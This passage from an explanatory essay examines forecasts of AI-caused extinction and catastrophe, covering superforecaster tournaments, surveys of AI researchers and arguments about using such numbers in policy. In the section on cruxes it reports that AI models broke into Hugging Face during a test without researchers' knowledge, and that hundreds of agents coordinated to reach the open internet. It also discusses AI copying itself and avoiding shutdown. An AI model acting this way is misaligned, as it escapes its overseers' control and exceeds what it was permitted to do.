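| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. In these cases, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in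 both fields, which explains both results.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumes no change or one that extends the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it still didn't beat the trend rule.

These results do little to help us choose between 1 per cent and 6 per cent for extinction by 2100. The rule that nothing will change did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. Applied to extinction, the same rule would have a perfect record until extinction happened. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and the long-term risk they expected.

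Waiting longer won't help much either. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving to 2100, and the experts gave it 94 per cent. If you trust the two estimates equally now and humanity does survive, your confidence in the superforecasters' estimate should rise only from 50 to 51 per cent.

The errors on AI questions matter more for forecasters whose low estimates depended on slow progress. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9 per cent. If he does, both groups will have been surprised again, but they could still disagree about whether such a system would kill everyone.

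### Eight weeks of argument about AI

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a second attempt to find out why people disagree, which the institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The project found the concerned participants, all experts, through staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on AI.

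This time the format was a much less plausible explanation for the disagreement. Participants read background material, argued online and met in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute judged that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, although one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out an important point, the concerned group's first argument that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

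At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10 per cent, and the concerned group's was 25 per cent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Many participants said the change wasn't due to the arguments they had heard.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes participants' search for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds about the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would be expected to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points, or 5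 per cent.

Commonly discussed subjects, such as AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, were weaker cruxes. Concerned participants would change their minds mostly in response to progress or failure in making AI pursue the aims its makers intend, while sceptics would look for lethal technologies or harmful attempts by AI to gain power. For both groups, one of the most informative signs would be whether their own peers had changed their minds.

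Events since then have supplied some of the evidence the sceptics wanted. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers' knowledge, according to insider.gr's Greek version of a September 2026 *Bloomberg* article. OpenAI and METR later reported that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. This demonstrates dangerous behaviour, but the crux concerned AI that can copy itself and resist shutdown, and breaking into a company doesn't establish that.

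### Agreement about the long run

The participants' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity was 30 per cent, and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. Severe harm included extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being.

Both groups also expected AI that surpasses humans at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental work to exist by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90 per cent and the concerned group at 88 per cent. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

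Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, which matters less for a future that has to last millions of years. A terminal catastrophe in 2450 would prevent that future as surely as one in 2050. But the 30 and 40 per cent figures aren't estimates of the chance of missing that future, because many of these outcomes leave survivors or successors who could still spread through space.

The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of a species as widespread as ours should be unlikely. They also thought killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, the comparison that produced Freitas-Groff's highest estimates. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics doubted were much use for prediction.

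Readers of the results disagreed about which side should learn from this. One suggested that the concerned group has to rely on theory, because anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that no technology has ever killed everyone. Another reader thought this was probably true but didn't make the arguments more reliable. This reader said that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records. The same reader thought people who work on AI safety might be biased, because their work matters enormously if they are right.

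The superforecasters' track records are a weaker guide here than they appear, because those records come from short-term questions and superforecasters did worse than experts on the tournament's AI questions.

### The newest surveys

The institute now also questions a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round of questions that covered catastrophes killing more than 10 per cent of the world's population, whether from any source or directly caused by AI. The median answers for AI, which insider.gr reports and dates to late spring 2026, were:

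| AI catastrophe by | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

The experts' figures are only about two to three times the superforecasters', compared with eight times for AI extinction in 2022. But these figures are for a milder outcome, a catastrophe with many survivors, and the tournament's groups were also closer together on catastrophe than on extinction, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the groups have converged.

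The experts' median estimates imply an annual risk of 0.06 to 0.09 per cent throughout the century. The median for each date may come from a different expert, so possibly no single expert holds this view. But the figures give no evidence that the typical expert expects most of the danger from AI to have passed by 2050, as some versions of the time of perils hypothesis would predict.

When participants assumed rapid progress in AI, their estimates roughly doubled. They answered before the Hugging Face incident, so their estimates could be higher now.

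A much larger survey produced a higher estimate. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent for the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median in the previous survey, in 2023, was 5 per cent.

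When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, adds that a quarter of the estimates were at or below 1 per cent. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so an outsider can't rely on a consensus.

The answers date from December 2024, well over a year before AI Impacts published them. As in the older survey that Ord cited, the expected date of advanced AI depended heavily on the wording of the question. The researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the date at 2098.

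### Different outcomes and time spans

The AI Impacts median is twice the expert panel's 5 per cent, but the two questions differ. AI Impacts set no deadline and counted a permanent loss of power even if nobody died. The panel's question required at least 800 million deaths by 2100. A person could consistently answer 10 per cent to the AI Impacts question and 5 per cent to the panel's.

Forecasters can give a milder outcome a higher probability even when the deadline is much earlier. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a June 2026 study by MIT researchers. Its 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI, and thought 18 of them each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Each of those chances is over 30 times the panel's 0.3 per cent for the same year. But a catastrophe in the MIT study could mean a million deaths, $100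 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a cyberattack that killed no one could count if it caused $100 billion in losses.

Reports of these studies can add to the confusion. IDM gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI as "near 3 per cent", but that was the experts' median. Superforecasters in the same tournament gave 0.38 per cent.

Organisers can misread their own questions too. Readers discussing *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its panel, say the institute corrected an error in an earlier report. The error concerned a question that involved predicting other people's judgements, which is different from predicting what will happen.

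### Who answers, and who influenced them

Some of the spread reflects who agreed to take part. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People who think extinction is a serious possibility have more reason to specialise in it and to spend months forecasting it. One commenter suggested that experts who joined such an unusual project might be more open to unusual beliefs, although nobody had measured this.

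Groups selected more strongly for concern about the risk give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100. Few people who put the risk at one in a million would make it their career. But those who enter the field because they think the risk is high may have good reasons for thinking so. Selection is therefore a reason to distrust the group's average, but it doesn't prove that the average is too high.

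AI Impacts tried to reach a broader group by writing to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading outlets, but only about 10 per cent responded. Half of the respondents gave a figure of at least 10 per cent. Among everyone invited, the share who would do so could be anywhere from about 5 per cent, if none of the non-respondents would, to about 95 per cent, if all of them would. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey's result depends on assuming that the people who answered resemble those who didn't. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such outlets.

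Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the previous AI Impacts survey and discussed its links to effective altruism. Critics of that movement say its attention to speculative futures distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This dispute about priorities doesn't show whether the estimated probability is too high.

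Shared influences can make a group look more certain than its evidence justifies. Aird warned about such influences in his database. The tournament's organisers gave participants earlier experts' estimates where these existed. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports that a forecaster on Metaculus thought a single comment had changed other users' estimates by about 10 per cent.

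Forecasts by AI language models may not solve this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a regularly updated set of them, which the institute says are approaching the accuracy of superforecasters. But the models were trained on human writing, presumably including many published estimates of extinction risk, so any agreement with human forecasters may be partly due to that training.

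### Starting assumptions and other people's opinions

Two people can also interpret new evidence in the same way and remain far apart. Suppose a sceptic starts with a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe and a concerned person with 20 per cent. Both then see evidence that they agree is five times as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The sceptic's estimate rises to about 0.5 per cent and the concerned person's to about 56 per cent, so the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 55.

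Forecasters' estimates also depend on how much weight they give to each other's opinions. If a sceptic at 0.12 per cent saw a 10 per cent chance that the concerned group's estimate of 20 per cent was right, the weighted average would be 2.1 per cent. That is nearly 18 times the sceptic's original estimate. A concerned person who made the same concession to the sceptics would fall only from 20 to 18 per cent. A sceptic who averages this way has to be almost certain that the other side is wrong to stay near 0.1 per cent.

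A sceptic can reject this method because it gives extreme claims so much influence. Averaging the logarithms of the two estimates with the same weights gives 0.2 per cent. Neither method is clearly right, and the choice between them changes the answer tenfold.

### Two forecasters and one formula

Almost all of these surveys are about catastrophe, which is only the first factor in the chance of a large cosmic future. Disagreements about settlement multiply with it. Here are two invented forecasters:

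| Factor | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation avoids terminal catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| It becomes able to settle other stars | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| It does so and the settlements last | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Chance of a large cosmic future** | 77% | 15% |
| **Chance of failure** | 23% | 85% |

The optimist and the pessimist differ by less than a factor of two on each line, and neither gives an extreme estimate, but the optimist's overall chance of success is five times the pessimist's.

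Most of the disagreement between the pessimist and the optimist is about settlement, which the surveys leave out. If a perfect forecasting tournament led the pessimist to accept the optimist's 0.95 for avoiding catastrophe, the pessimist's estimate of the chance of failure would fall only from 85 to 76 per cent. If the pessimist instead kept 0.6 for avoiding catastrophe but accepted both of the optimist's figures for settlement, it would fall to 51 per cent.

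The main disagreement in the real tournament has even less effect. If extinction by 2100 were the only possible catastrophe, replacing the superforecasters' estimate of 1 per cent with the experts' 6 per cent would raise the optimist's estimate of the chance of failure from 20 to 24 per cent, and the pessimist's from 75 to 76.5 per cent.

The gap between 1 and 6 per cent becomes important if it continues in later centuries. A risk of 1 per cent a century leaves a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years, while 6 per cent a century leaves a 0.2 per cent chance. The two groups' expectations for the period after 2100 therefore matter far more here than their expectations for the years before it, but the tournament's estimates stop at 2100.

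### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Some critics think such probabilities shouldn't guide governments at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case about AI in 2024 and republished it in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They think the main effect of quoting such a probability is to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification".

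If someone announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing the evidence. People tend to trust probabilities because most of the ones they see come from a tested method. Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI do not come from such a method, and may be no more than guesses.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, to be legitimate, a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify itself to them. Someone who gives odds on a horse race doesn't owe anyone a reason, because people can ignore the odds. But they say a government shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and it can't explain a number that the forecaster can't explain.

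They argue that nobody can build a useful quantitative model of this risk, but they don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the institute's panel of AI experts and considers its work extremely valuable.

The tournament's results support much of this. Accuracy on short-term questions didn't show who was better at long-term forecasting, and debate didn't lead the forecasters to agree. Changing the question's format and examples changed the public's answer by a factor of 750,000. The 6 per cent estimate is not a measurement like the failure rate of a machine part.

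One reply is that decisions imply a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a safety policy would remove a tenth of the chance that AI kills all eight billion people, and the same money could save a million lives elsewhere. Counting only present lives, the policy saves more on average if the chance of that disaster is above 1 in 800. An official who makes this comparison and rejects the policy is acting as if the chance is lower.

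The risk estimate is still a guess, and so is the claim that the policy removes a tenth of the risk. Governments weigh rights and fairness as well as lives. But officials can use the calculation to see what they would need to believe to support the policy, and they can explain that to the public.

It also shows when a range is enough. The table gives the threshold for policies of different costs:

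| Lives the money could save elsewhere | The policy saves more lives if the chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 800 |
| 100 million | 1 in 8 |

This rough comparison treats every participant's estimate of AI catastrophe as the chance that everyone dies. The sceptics' estimate is 0.12 per cent, or 1 in 833, and the concerned group's is 20 per cent, or 1 in 5. Both are far above the threshold for the cheapest policy, so the two groups could support it without settling their dispute. Whether the most expensive policy is justified depends on which group is right. The threshold for the middle policy is almost exactly the sceptics' estimate. When asked for odds, the public answered 1 in 30 million, which is too low to justify any of the three policies.

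A reader of Hanania's article similarly argued that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction justify much the same policy. People who disagree about the probability can also agree on a policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

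The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the bar for taking a risk seriously should be low when the possible harm is extreme. He criticises an editorial in *Nature* for dismissing warnings about AI as "fearmongering narratives". Some of the field's leading scientists, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, had given those warnings, and the journal hadn't assembled comparable expertise to show that the warnings were wrong. On this view, uncertainty about a risk's probability is a reason to investigate it.

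A low bar for investigating a danger doesn't justify an expensive response to it. It also creates a problem known as Pascal's mugging, in which anyone can demand attention by describing a huge disaster with a tiny probability. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* (2025) proposes minimum requirements for such claims to meet before they influence a decision. Anyone making such a claim should be confident of a lower bound for the probability and an upper bound for the impact, and should check whether other hypotheses have similar or larger stakes. The paper applies these requirements to speculative technologies based on new physics, but they would also be useful for AI. The lower bound is hard to establish there, because individual estimates in the tournament went down to zero.

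Another reader of Hanania's article pointed out that forecasters may give a low risk because they already expect governments to regulate AI. If so, their forecasts can't be a reason not to regulate it. A forecaster who thinks the risk is 2 per cent with regulation and 10 per cent without it would answer 2 per cent if they were sure regulation was coming. An official deciding whether to introduce the regulation needs both numbers, but most surveys collect only one.
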